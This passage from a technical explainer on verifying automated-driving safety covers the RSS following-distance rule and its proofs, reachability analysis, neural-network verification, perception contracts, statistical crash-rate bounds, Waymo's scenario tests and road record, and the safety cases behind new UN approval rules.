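The formula compares only the two stopping points, but it also rules out an earlier collision, provided b is no greater than B. In such a collision, the ego vehicle would be moving at least as fast as the other car. Because its brakes are no stronger, it would need at least as much distance to stop, so its stopping point would lie at or beyond the other car's. A gap larger than d makes that impossible.

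In the motorway cut-in from earlier, the ego vehicle travels at 30 m/s and the other car at 22 m/s. With ρ at 1 second, a at 2 m/s², b at 4 m/s² and B at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle covers 31 metres before braking and 128 metres while braking, and the other car covers 30 metres. The safe gap is therefore about 129 metres. The actual gap was 20 metres, and braking at 1.6 m/s² was enough to avoid a collision. RSS requires a much larger gap because the other car might brake as hard as it can.

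RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) explains that a situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short. A car in the next lane can therefore be 20 metres ahead without danger until it starts to move across. While the situation is safe, the ego vehicle may accelerate or brake freely within its limits. Once a car ahead in its lane is too close, the ego vehicle must brake within ρ seconds at a rate of at least b.

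This short derivation at first contained a small error, which an engineer at a parts supplier noticed. Alexander Braun (2018) wrote out a corrected version in *Minimum safe distance*. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, proved the rule in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion. In their model, both cars can choose any permitted acceleration, so the theorem covers every controller that keeps to the rule, however its developers built it. The key step is to show that the ego vehicle's position plus its stopping distance never exceeds the same sum for the car in front.

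Strauss and Mitsch then derived specific controllers from the model and compiled them into Python, with a proof that each step preserves safety. Engineers can also compile a model that has not yet been proved safe and look for crashes in simulation. Any crash is a counterexample to the model's safety, because the code does only what the model allows.

### What the distance assumes

The proof holds on the road only if several assumptions do:

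- The ego vehicle knows the gap and both speeds.
- It responds within ρ seconds and can brake at b, whatever the road surface, slope or load.
- The car in front never slows faster than B. A car that runs into a stationary lorry does.
- Both cars drive forwards along the lane, and the gap was safe to begin with.

RSS has another formula for two cars driving towards each other, both of which must brake. With the same values and both cars at 20 m/s, the required gap is 163 metres.

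The result depends heavily on the chosen values. If worn tyres limit the ego vehicle to 3 m/s² in the cut-in example, the safe gap grows from 129 to 171 metres, and a car that keeps 129 metres no longer has the guarantee. *Hermes Seal* (2026) uses the RSS formula to calculate that a car at 30 mph needs 25.6 metres to stop before a stationary object, which implies braking at about 7.4 m/s² and no acceleration during the response time. The cut-in values would give 44 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left the values to be settled in discussion with regulators, but *VLM-CASE* (2026) points out that no single set suits all conditions.

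Cautious values strengthen the guarantee but make the rule less useful for other purposes. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates critical scenarios, replaces the RSS distances with shorter ones based on physical limits, because the RSS distances would class too many manageable situations as unsafe.

### Checking a path against every permitted movement

Reachability analysis is more general than RSS, which needs a separate formula for each type of encounter. A program calculates every position that other road users could occupy over the next few seconds, and accepts a planned path only if the ego vehicle stays clear of all of them.

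Suppose another car is travelling at 22 m/s, with its rear 40 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's front bumper. The other car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². The ego vehicle plans to continue at 30 m/s.

| Time | Possible positions of the other car's rear | Planned position of the ego vehicle's front |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 s | 58–63 m | 30 m |
| 2 s | 68–88 m | 60 m |
| 3 s | 70–115 m | 90 m |

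The plan stays clear of the other car for two seconds but not for three, and after two seconds it would be too late to brake. The ego vehicle needs 56 metres to stop from 30 m/s at 8 m/s², and the other car could stop with its rear at 70 metres. The ego vehicle can therefore keep its speed for only about 0.47 seconds before it must brake.

A planner can deal with this by proposing a path in two parts, such as 0.4 seconds at constant speed followed by full braking to a standstill. If the program accepts the path, the ego vehicle starts to follow it and measures the traffic again, and the planner proposes a new path. Usually the other car has not braked, the new path also passes, and the ego vehicle never carries out the emergency stop. If the new path fails, the ego vehicle follows the rest of the old one, which the program has already checked. A neural network can propose the paths, because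 the check does not depend on how the planner found them.

On a real road, the possible positions form complicated shapes. The program encloses them in simpler shapes, such as polygons, and covers whole intervals of time so that it cannot miss a collision between two instants. Both steps enlarge the set of positions it treats as possible, which preserves the guarantee but can make the program reject a safe path.

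The sets also grow quickly. In the table, the range of possible positions widens from 5 metres after one second to 45 metres after three. If oncoming cars could also cross the centre line at any moment, there would soon be no acceptable path. Engineers therefore usually exclude movements that break traffic rules, so the guarantee doesn't cover a driver who breaks them.

Reachability analysis can also handle uncertainty about the surroundings. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, describes an underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and cables in currents that are only partly known. Its developers use reachability analysis during operation to account for the uncertain currents.

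### A traffic logic without speeds

Multi-Lane Spatial Logic, which Martin Hilscher and colleagues introduced in 2011, leaves out vehicle dynamics altogether. It describes a motorway as parallel lanes on which each car has a reservation, the stretch of road that it occupies plus the distance it needs to stop. A car can also make a claim, which marks space it would like to use, much like an indicator. The safety requirement is a formula, like those that describe abstract scenarios:

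¬∃ c, d : c ≠ d ∧ ⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩

Here re(c) means "reserved by car c", and the angle brackets mean "somewhere on the road". The formula therefore requires that no two cars ever reserve the same space.

To change lanes, a car follows a fixed procedure:

1. It claims a space in the next lane.
2. If the claim overlaps another car's claim or reservation, it withdraws the claim.
3. Otherwise it turns the claim into a reservation and moves over, holding space in both lanes.
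4. It gives up its space in the old lane.

The proof considers each kind of event in turn and shows that none can create the first overlap. Making or withdrawing a claim does not change any reservation. The check in the second step makes it safe to turn a claim into a reservation. While the cars drive, a separate distance controller keeps their reservations apart. The proof works for any number of cars, and for lorries as well as motorcycles, because it treats a stopping distance as a length.

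The logic assumes that the distance controller works, so engineers must prove that separately, for example with the proof for RSS. It also assumes that every car follows the procedure and can see the others' claims. In the cut-in example, with braking at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle's reservation extends 56 metres ahead. The other car would detect that its claim, 20 metres ahead, overlaps this reservation and stay in its lane, but a human driver may move over anyway. The theorem is therefore useful for designing lane changes between cooperating automated cars but is weak evidence about mixed traffic.

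### What verifiers can prove about neural networks

RSS, reachability analysis and the traffic logic all take the positions of other road users as given. In a car with learned perception, those positions come from a neural network. A neural-network verifier tries to prove that the network's output has a stated property for every input in a region.

Proving a property of a neural network is difficult even when the network is small. Many networks consist of ReLU nodes, which pass on a positive value unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each node has two cases, so a network with 300 nodes can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations. A verifier can rule out many of them together, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

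*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) describes results for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. One version uses 45 networks, each with five inputs and 300 ReLU nodes. The researchers took about 2.66 million inputs with known answers and grouped similar inputs with the same answer. They used a verifier to try to prove that the network gives that answer throughout the region around each group. They succeeded for 125 regions. For another 52, they could rule out only particular wrong answers. The analysis also found inputs for which the network advised a strong right turn although there was no conflict.

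Camera images are much harder to handle because they give a network so many inputs. A colour picture of 1,000 by 600 pixels contains 1.8 million numbers. The best verifiers can now handle some image classifiers with millions of parameters, but they typically prove only that small changes to one particular picture do not change the network's answer. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, still describe verification as limited to networks of modest size, while perception networks can have millions or billions of parameters. The developers of the underwater vehicle made some progress with perception by verifying networks that interpret its sonar images.

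Even with a faster verifier, there would be no specification of what a pedestrian looks like in pixels, and a proof about slight changes to one image doesn't cover all other images.

### Contracts between perception and planning

Engineers can avoid analysing the whole system at once by giving each part a contract, which states what the part assumes and what it guarantees. Păsăreanu and colleagues use the example of a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light is red. They split this requirement in two:

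- If perception reports a red light, the car stops within three seconds.
- If the light is red, perception reports a red light.

Engineers can prove the first statement with ordinary methods. They can prove the second only for regions of similar images, as with ACAS Xu, so the guarantee for the whole car applies only when the camera image falls within one of those regions. For other images, the paper proposes a guard that detects the mismatch while the car is driving and triggers a fail-safe action.

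A contract can also allow for errors. Suppose perception never overestimates the gap to the car in front by more than 3 metres. In the RSS example, the ego vehicle is then safe if the measured gap is at least 132 metres, and proving this doesn't require reasoning about pixels.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (2021), Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues calculated how large a perception error the controller could tolerate and then measured how often perception stayed within that limit. In their notation, x is the state of the vehicle, e the environment, and M(x, e) the set of perception outputs that the model allows. M is an over-approximation if the real output lies in M(x, e) for every x and every e. Any safety proof that uses M then also holds for the real system.

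They applied this to a simulated electric vehicle that used a network called LaneNet to stay in its lane. They divided the vehicle's possible positions and headings into cells, with at least 300 images per cell. For each cell, they fitted a simple formula for the network's typical output and calculated how far the output could deviate without increasing the vehicle's tracking error. A program then checked the controller's code against the resulting model.

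With 160 cells, the share of real outputs that fell within the permitted set was above 90% in several cells but close to zero in others, including those where the vehicle was already centred and pointing straight ahead. Almost any perception error in that position increases the tracking error, although this does little harm. Smaller cells and fewer types of road gave better results. A simulated farm robot driving between crop rows showed the same pattern.

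Even 90% does not meet the definition, which requires every output to lie in the set. Hsieh and colleagues also warn against reading the figure as the probability that the vehicle is safe, because it depends on how they chose the test images. An output outside the set may still be safe, because the set's simple shape excludes some safe outputs.

### Why data make the guarantee statistical

The proof requires the contract to hold for every state and environment, but data can show only that it held for a sample. Suppose 3,000 independent images all satisfy the contract. The 3/n bound then gives 95% confidence that fewer than one image in 1,000 violates it. At ten images a second, that still allows one violation every 100 seconds on average. For braking, the important rate is how often several violations occur together, as in the low-sun example.

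In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) analysed emergency braking with the YOLO11 object detector. They drove towards a stationary car 500 times at constant speed in the CARLA simulator and collected 181,000 images. They then divided the distance to the obstacle into ranges and estimated an interval for the detection probability in each. A model checker used these intervals to calculate the lowest and highest probability that the car stops safely.

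The confidence intervals have to be wide because engineers need 99.75% confidence in each one to be 95% confident in all 20 together. Even if the network detects the obstacle in all 300 images from one range, the probability of a miss in that range could still be about 2%. The team widened the intervals further because detection can also vary within a range.

They compared the calculation with 500 braking runs that began at 20 m/s, 50 metres from the obstacle. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the braking system was very poor, but it was still useful for testing the method. The calculated range contained the measured probability of a safe stop for every choice of distance ranges, whereas an earlier method that used single estimates instead of intervals never did.

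The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the data. Cleaveland and colleagues assume that a fitted curve captures how much detection varies within each range. They also compute their intervals as if the images were independent, although successive images from one approach look much alike.

Pooling data from different conditions can hide a serious weakness. Watson and colleagues studied TaxiNet, a network developed by Boeing that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. It estimated the aircraft's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. They therefore built a separate model for each condition and calculated the worst-case probability of the aircraft straying too far from the centreline over two successive periods. In all cases, the aircraft had at least a 90% chance of starting on the centreline with the correct heading.

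| Light | Worst-case probability of straying too far |
| --- | --- |
| Bright, then bright | 3% |
| Bright, then dark | 32% |
| Dark, then bright | 37% |
| Dark, then dark | 55% |
| One model for all images | 31% |

The single model greatly overstates the risk in bright light and understates it in the dark. But the separate models use the measured frequencies as if they were exact, so their figures lack the safety margin that Cleaveland and colleagues add.

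Watson and colleagues also bound the probability of an error over a longer journey. If it is at most ε in each segment, it is at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ over k segments, in any order. This requires every segment to end in a condition from which the next can safely begin, as in the earlier argument for combining local situations into a route. With ε at 1%, the bound for 50 segments is about 40%.

A model may also stop covering the system when the car moves to a new environment. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, use new data to estimate the probability that the old model still covers it. This gives a two-layer guarantee, such as 95% confidence that the system is safe with a probability of at least 99.9%. They tested the method on a simulated waypoint-following task and a simple benchmark in which a car must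 climb a hill, where it reliably distinguished familiar environments from changed ones.

A safety guarantee proved on a model is limited by the confidence that the model applies. If there is a 5% chance that it does not, the overall guarantee cannot exceed 95%, even if the probability of failure in the model is at most one in a million. More data can raise this limit, but only for environments like those where engineers collected the data.

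### Monitoring the assumptions

One objection is that these proofs cover the easy part of driving. Stopping distances follow from basic physics. Noticing a pedestrian in low sun is harder, and there the proofs rely on an assumption about perception. Burgio, Ferrando and Villani (2024), in *Open Challenges in the Formal Verification of Autonomous Driving*, support formal methods but acknowledge that an abstraction can omit critical behaviour and that its assumptions are hard to guarantee in practice.

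But the easy part still goes wrong. The autopilots that Li and colleagues tested in 2024 often crashed even though they received exact positions. A proof can prevent such failures. It also gives the exact conditions that must hold for the car to be safe, and the car can check some of them as it drives.

Strauss and Mitsch use a tool called ModelPlex to check whether measurements from the road fit the model. Before the car drives, the tool converts the model into a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly. On the road, the computer puts two successive measurements into the formula to check whether the model allows the change between them. Suppose the measurements are 0.1 seconds apart and the model limits the other car's braking to 8 m/s². A drop in its speed from 22 to 21.2 m/s is just within the limit. A drop to 21 m/s means it is braking at 10 m/s², so the proof no longer applies and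 the ego vehicle should switch to an emergency response.

That warning may come too late. If the car in front has hit a lorry, the ego vehicle detects the wrong assumption only after the gap has become too short. Engineers could instead adapt the assumptions to the conditions in advance. *VLM-CASE* proposes using a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to adjust the safety limits to the surroundings. But the proof then depends on another learned component to recognise, say, an icy road.

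A monitor also depends on what the sensors detect. If perception misses a pedestrian, the monitor receives data showing an empty road and raises no alarm. Detections may also be uncertain, so Burgio and colleagues recommend monitors that account for this uncertainty.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rely on redundancy to deal with missed objects. Their target is one fatality in a billion hours of driving, and they argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded data are enough to validate the sensing. If two independent systems each make a dangerous error in one hour out of 100,000, both will do so in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. But if the same fog causes both to fail, they could fail together as often as once in 100,000 hours.

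## From scenario results to an estimated crash rate

To turn scenario results into a crash rate, engineers multiply how often each class of scenario occurs by the probability of a crash in it, and add up the results:

R = Σ eᵢ · pᵢ + U

R is the number of crashes per kilometre. The exposure eᵢ is the number of times per kilometre that the car meets a scenario of class i, and pᵢ is the probability of a crash in one such encounter. U is the contribution to R from situations outside the library. "Crash" must mean the same outcome throughout, such as any contact or a serious injury.

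Neurohr and colleagues doubt that a simple pass rate is suitable for safety goals. Such a rate doesn't account for how often each scenario occurs on the road. Suppose a system crashes in 1 of 1,000 cut-in tests and in 100 of 1,000 tests with a wrong-way driver. It meets a cut-in every 10 km and a wrong-way driver once in 10 million km. Cut-ins then contribute 0.1 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁴ crashes per kilometre, and wrong-way drivers contribute 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸. Cut-ins therefore cause 10,000 times as many crashes on the road, even though wrong-way drivers account for 100 of the 101 failed tests.

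The classes must not overlap. If the library has one class for cut-ins and another for wet roads, the sum counts a crash in a wet cut-in twice. Using separate classes for wet cut-ins, dry cut-ins and other events on wet roads avoids this. The classes must not leave gaps either, because the sum leaves out crashes from a missing class unless U includes them. Neurohr and colleagues therefore ask developers to show that their classes are complete or to justify each omission.

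### Estimating the terms

Engineers estimate exposure by counting events in recorded traffic and dividing by the distance driven. If they find 100 independent cut-ins in 1,000 km, the estimated exposure is 0.1 per kilometre, with a 95% margin of error of about 20%. Dangerous events are often too rare to count this way. Engineers can instead count a more common precursor, such as pedestrians near the road, but they then have to assume how often it turns into a conflict.

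Exposure measured in one place may be badly wrong in another. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) compares the Phoenix suburb of Chandler with the denser areas that Waymo planned to serve next. Compared with Chandler, crowds of more than 20 pedestrians were 50 times as likely in San Francisco, and fast scooter and skateboard riders passing close to the car were 17 times as frequent in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The driving system can also change its own exposure. If it leaves larger gaps than human drivers do, more cars may cut in.

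To estimate pᵢ, engineers draw runs at random from the natural mix of speeds, gaps and other values within the class, or use importance sampling and correct for the bias it introduces. U is the hardest term to estimate. Existing methods can estimate how often new scenarios will occur, but not how likely the system is to crash in them.

### One cut-in every ten kilometres

Suppose the car meets one cut-in per 10 km and passes 10,000 randomly sampled cut-in runs without a crash. By the 3/n bound, the crash probability per cut-in is below 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. Multiplying by 0.1 cut-ins per kilometre gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ crashes per kilometre, or one crash every 33,000 km. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ per kilometre. The bound is far too weak to be useful, because for cut-ins alone it is 13 times the human rate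 for all injury crashes.

Lowering the bound to 10⁻⁸ per kilometre requires showing that the crash probability per cut-in is below 10⁻⁷, which takes about 30 million runs without a crash. At ten seconds a run, 1,000 simulators would need three and a half days. That is practical for object-level simulation, but sensor-level simulation may take much longer.

A real scenario library has many classes, and adding up a separate bound for each takes more runs than necessary. With 100 classes, each as common as cut-ins, every class would need a bound of 10⁻¹⁰ to keep the total at 10⁻⁸. That takes 3 billion crash-free runs per class, or 300 billion in total. If engineers instead draw runs from all the classes in proportion to their exposure, a single bound covers the whole mixture and 3 billion crash-free runs are enough. Separate bounds require more runs because adding them allows for every class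 being at its upper bound at once.

### Errors that more runs cannot reduce

The bound of 10⁻⁸ covers only sampling error. Some modest mistakes elsewhere would add much more:

| Source of error | Example | Addition to the crash rate per km |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling | 30 million clean runs | Up to 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Exposure | Cut-ins are twice as common as assumed | Up to another 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Simulation | The simulator misses one crash per million cut-ins | 10 × 10⁻⁸ |
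| Missing class | The car meets it every 15,000 km and crashes once in 1,000 encounters | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

The missing class in the last row could easily go unnoticed, because a situation that never appears in highD's 44,500 km of driving could still occur that often. Another 30 million runs would also not reveal a simulator error, such as glare that is too weak.

Some researchers simulate continuous traffic instead of separate scenarios, so they don't have to define scenario classes or measure exposure to each one. They calculate the crash rate directly from the simulated distance. *TeraSim* (2025) tested Autoware's planner this way in about 6,000 episodes. Although the planner received exact positions, it crashed 4.16 × 10⁻³ times per mile, about 2,000 times the human rate.

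The traffic model then becomes the main source of error. Riedmaier and colleagues describe a simulation by Kitajima and colleagues of part of a Japanese city, in which accidents fell from 859 with purely manual driving to 156 with mostly automated vehicles. The simulations covered 80,000 km. Even if the manual traffic drove all of that distance, it averaged one accident every 93 km. Real drivers crash far less often, so the absolute numbers are not a credible forecast. The relative improvement is only as reliable as the simulation's model of human error.

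### Comparing the system with a reference driver

Developers can avoid estimating exposure by running the system and a model of a human driver through the same scenarios. If the system's crash probability is no higher than the human model's in every class, its Σ eᵢpᵢ is no higher, whatever the exposures are. A lower average crash probability across all tests would not guarantee this, because the system could do better in classes that are common in the tests and worse in a class that is more common on the road.

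The argument holds only if both drivers meet each scenario class equally often. It also covers only the classes in the library, and both drivers' results depend on the same simulator.

The choice of model determines how demanding the comparison is. Some regulations use a driver with a fixed reaction time. Waymo uses a model called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, eyes on the conflict", which represents a sober driver who is already looking at the danger. No real driver is always this attentive. Waymo fitted the model to recordings of human crashes and near-crashes. Its response time varies with the situation and is shorter when another car's surprising movement becomes obvious quickly. It tries braking, swerving left and swerving right, and takes the best result, whereas a person would have to choose one.

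### Replaying fatal crashes in Chandler

In 2021, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues tested how Waymo's system would have handled fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona (*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*). They identified 107 from 2008 to 2017 and kept the 72 that met their criteria, which included a suitable vehicle, an accurate map and a speed limit of at most 45 mph. An outside engineering firm reconstructed each crash from police reports and other evidence without knowing the study's purpose.

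The researchers ran 91 simulations, each replacing one driver with Waymo's February 2021 software. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected action began the conflict, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in the other 39.

A vehicle driven by Waymo's software keeps to the speed limit, so it might have avoided a crash just by arriving later than a speeding driver. To prevent this, Scanlon and colleagues adjusted the vehicle's starting position so that it would still collide if neither vehicle reacted. The other vehicle then took no evasive action, which made the test harder.

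In the initiator's role, the software avoided all 52 crashes. In the responder's role, it avoided 32 of 39 (82%), made 4 less severe (10%) and left 3 unchanged (8%). In all three unchanged crashes, another vehicle hit the software's vehicle from behind. In one of the less severe crashes, the impact speed fell from 51 to 29 mph and the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 29% to 12%.

These results show that the software could avoid many mistakes that kill people today. In the initiator's role, it often only had to stay in its lane, give way or stop at a red light. But crash records leave out situations that people handle well and the software might not, so the study cannot give a net change in the crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues say it is not a comprehensive estimate of safety impact. They used one reconstruction per crash and average sensor performance, and most of the surrounding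 traffic was missing.

*Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2022) used the same crashes to compare Waymo's software with NIEON. It covered the 16 responder cases in which the software had needed to brake or swerve urgently. The software prevented 12 of these crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, while NIEON prevented 10 and reduced the risk by 84%.

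NIEON began each emergency at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen, so the comparison isolates the emergency reaction. NIEON also benefits from Waymo's cautious driving beforehand. A difference of two crashes in 16 is weak evidence of a general advantage, but the results suggest that an attentive human could have prevented many of these deaths.

### Waymo's collision-avoidance tests

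There were too few Chandler crashes to check a new release. Waymo's larger test program, which Kusano and colleagues described in 2022, used more than 13,000 scenarios before driverless service began in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The other party was a pedestrian or cyclist in 48% of them. Most scenarios used sensor data recorded on a test track, and Waymo generated synthetic data for those too dangerous or impractical to stage.

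The scenarios fell into 35 groups by type of conflict. In every group, the software had to have no more collisions and no more serious-injury events than NIEON. It also had to meet this standard for all vehicle conflicts combined and for all pedestrian and cyclist conflicts combined. The second of these combined comparisons used a faster-reacting version of NIEON. Kusano and colleagues report that the software met the criteria.

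To check the simulator, Waymo repeated about 70 scenarios on a test track with soft dummies. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track tests did. This guards against false confidence in those cases, but the track tests did not cover collisions with other cars, which are too dangerous to stage.

Kusano and colleagues did not try to estimate a crash rate. They did not weight the scenarios by exposure, and they favoured cases that separate good reactions from poor ones, leaving out many in which NIEON would always or never avoid a collision. The tests also covered only conflicts that other road users start, and excluded failures such as a broken sensor.

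The study contains rare evidence about the size of U. Waymo's researchers reviewed 419 conflicts in which a test driver had taken over and a simulation showed that the software would otherwise have had a collision. The library had no scenario for 106 of them (25%), many of which involved vehicles leaving driveways or parking spaces in unexpected ways. If those 419 events were representative, a sum over the existing library would have left out a quarter of such collisions, so U would be a third as large as the known part. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but measuring how much this reduced the gap would require a new set of events.

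### The record on the road

Waymo's fleet has now driven enough miles for injury rates to be measured directly. The table shows its record over 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The counts are calculated from the reductions that Waymo reports. The confidence intervals come from a Poisson calculation that treats the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
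| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

These are company figures, but the crash reports behind them are public, so other researchers can repeat the calculation. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists appeared in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 and covered 56.7 million miles. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes.

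The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, independently reached a similar conclusion. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting only crashes that people would typically report to the police. The study compared 50 million Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports an 81% reduction in injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

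Insurance claims avoid some of the problems with police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison over 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars. The reductions were 86% and 90% against recent human-driven cars, which have modern driver assistance, so newer vehicles explain little of Waymo's advantage.

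### Objections to the human benchmark

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone (Streetsblog USA, 2026). Waymo says it cannot calculate a crash rate for sober or attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The injury crash rate of Waymo's fleet is 18% of the human average, so careful drivers would do better only if their rate were even lower, which the data do not rule out.

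Police records also miss many human crashes. Waymo assumes that they miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be about 74%, down from 82%.

The choice of outcome matters more in individual cities. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco (90%), but IIHS found only a 35% reduction in police-reportable crashes there, compared with 76% in Phoenix. Streetsblog USA notes that inconsistent police reporting standards may explain the low figure. In Austin, IIHS found a rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

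Waymo adjusts the benchmark for where its cars drive within each city and excludes human driving on freeways. It cannot adjust for the time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Its main cities also have little snow. According to Quartz (2026), the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The results therefore apply to that service in those places and may not hold for a car sold for use anywhere.

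### Did the tests predict the outcome?

The Chandler simulations and the fleet record agree on which crashes Waymo's system avoids best:

| Crash type | Chandler simulations, 2021 | Injury crashes to June 2026, Waymo against human benchmark |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single vehicle | All 6 avoided | 2 against 72 (−97%) |
| Intersection, between vehicles | All but 4 avoided | 15 against 404 (−96%) |
| Pedestrian | All 16 avoided | 7 against 93 (−93%) |
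| Cyclist | All 4 avoided | 9 against 65 (−86%) |
| Rear-end | 2 of 5 avoided | 88 against 169 (−48%) |

Rear-end crashes stand out in both columns. A car can avoid hitting the vehicle in front, but it can do little about a driver who hits it from behind while it waits at a light. IIHS found the same difference, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often.

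This agreement is encouraging, but it is far from confirming a prediction. The simulations covered fatal crashes in one suburb and used 2021 software, while the fleet data cover all injury crashes in five areas and include many later releases. An engineer could also have guessed the pattern without a simulation, knowing that the software monitors the road continuously and obeys traffic lights.

Waymo came closer to forecasting a rate with what it calls simulated deployments, which estimate how often the software would have collided, for comparison with human benchmarks (*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, 2020). In one version, a test driver supervises the car on public roads, and engineers simulate what would have happened without each takeover. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) used this method in the Phoenix area. Scanlon and colleagues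 summarise that the cars had 18 actual contacts and another 29 in simulation over 6.1 million miles in 2019, or about 7.7 contacts per million miles. This estimate covers miles already driven with a supervisor on board, and the later fleet's injury rates cannot test it because most contacts injure nobody.

None of these Waymo studies reports an exposure-weighted crash rate that the company estimated from scenario tests and then checked against driverless miles. Waymo says its fleet data validate, after deployment, the process it uses to approve releases. The low injury rate supports that process as a whole, but it cannot show how much the scenario tests contributed, because Waymo also relies on hazard analysis, supervised driving and gradual expansion.

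A direct check would require a developer to publish the expected rate, with an uncertainty interval, before launch for a named release, area and type of crash. At Waymo's current rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, measuring the rate to within about 20% would take roughly 100 crashes, or 150 million miles. Software updates over that distance would also have to leave the risk unchanged.

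## Safety cases, approval rules and the record on the road

A developer has to argue that a driverless service is safe before launching it, without waiting for 150 million miles of crash data. The available evidence is mostly hazard analyses, test results and perhaps a few proofs about simplified models. A safety case sets out the argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its broad claims depend on narrower ones, and the narrowest depend on evidence such as a test report. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree in goal structuring notation (GSN), which has separate symbols for claims, assumptions, evidence and the reasoning that connects them.

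### From the top claim to a test result

Suppose a developer plans a driverless motorway service and has run 30 million object-level simulations of cut-ins without a crash. With one cut-in every 10 km, that is enough to support the bound of 10⁻⁸ crashes per kilometre calculated earlier. The table shows the branch of the safety case that leads down to this result.

| Claim or evidence | What supports it |
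| --- | --- |
| The ADS is acceptably safe on these motorways | **Judgement** about how much risk is acceptable |
| Each hazard on the developer's list adds an acceptable risk | **Judgement** that the list is complete |
| Planning errors in cut-ins cause fewer than 10⁻⁸ crashes per km | **Judgement** that this is a reasonable share of the total risk |
| The car meets one cut-in per 10 km | Measurement, and **judgement** that the recorded roads resemble these ones |
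| The planner crashes in fewer than one in 10 million cut-ins | Calculation, and **judgement** that simulated cut-ins resemble real ones |
| 30 million simulated cut-ins, no crash | Measurement |

If the engineers are 95% sure of each of the five judgements, and the judgements are independent, they can be only about 77% sure (0.95⁵) that all five are right. Another 30 million clean runs would halve the calculated bound on the crash probability but leave the 77% unchanged. If any of the judgements is wrong, this branch no longer shows that the car is safe, although the car may still be safe.

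The branch covers only planning, because object-level simulation bypasses perception. Another branch must cover cars that perception detects late or not at all. The engineers could also replace the simulations with a proof, such as the one for the RSS following distance, but they would need evidence for the proof's assumptions about braking and response times.

Two standards guide this work. ISO 21448, from 2022, mostly concerns the list of hazards. When a hazard arises although no component has failed, the standard attributes it to a "functional insufficiency". This means that the specification is wrong or incomplete, or that the sensors and software cannot meet it, as when low sun delays a detection. Developers must reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk meets a criterion that they themselves must justify.

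UL 4600 covers the safety case as a whole. Underwriters Laboratories, an American standards and testing organisation, published it in 2020. It lists the topics a safety case must address, but does not prescribe a set of tests or an acceptable level of risk. It also requires developers to keep checking their assumptions once the vehicles are in service.

### What the UN rules ask for

Regulators are now building approval around arguments of this kind. In June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted two closely related sets of rules, UN Regulation No. 185 (R185) and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26). It adopted two because countries control vehicles differently. R185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before sale and other member countries recognise the approval. GTR 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that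 also includes countries without such approvals, notably the United States.

The website GlobalAutoRegs follows vehicle regulation. According to its summary of the proposal for GTR 26, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a manufacturer has to do four things:

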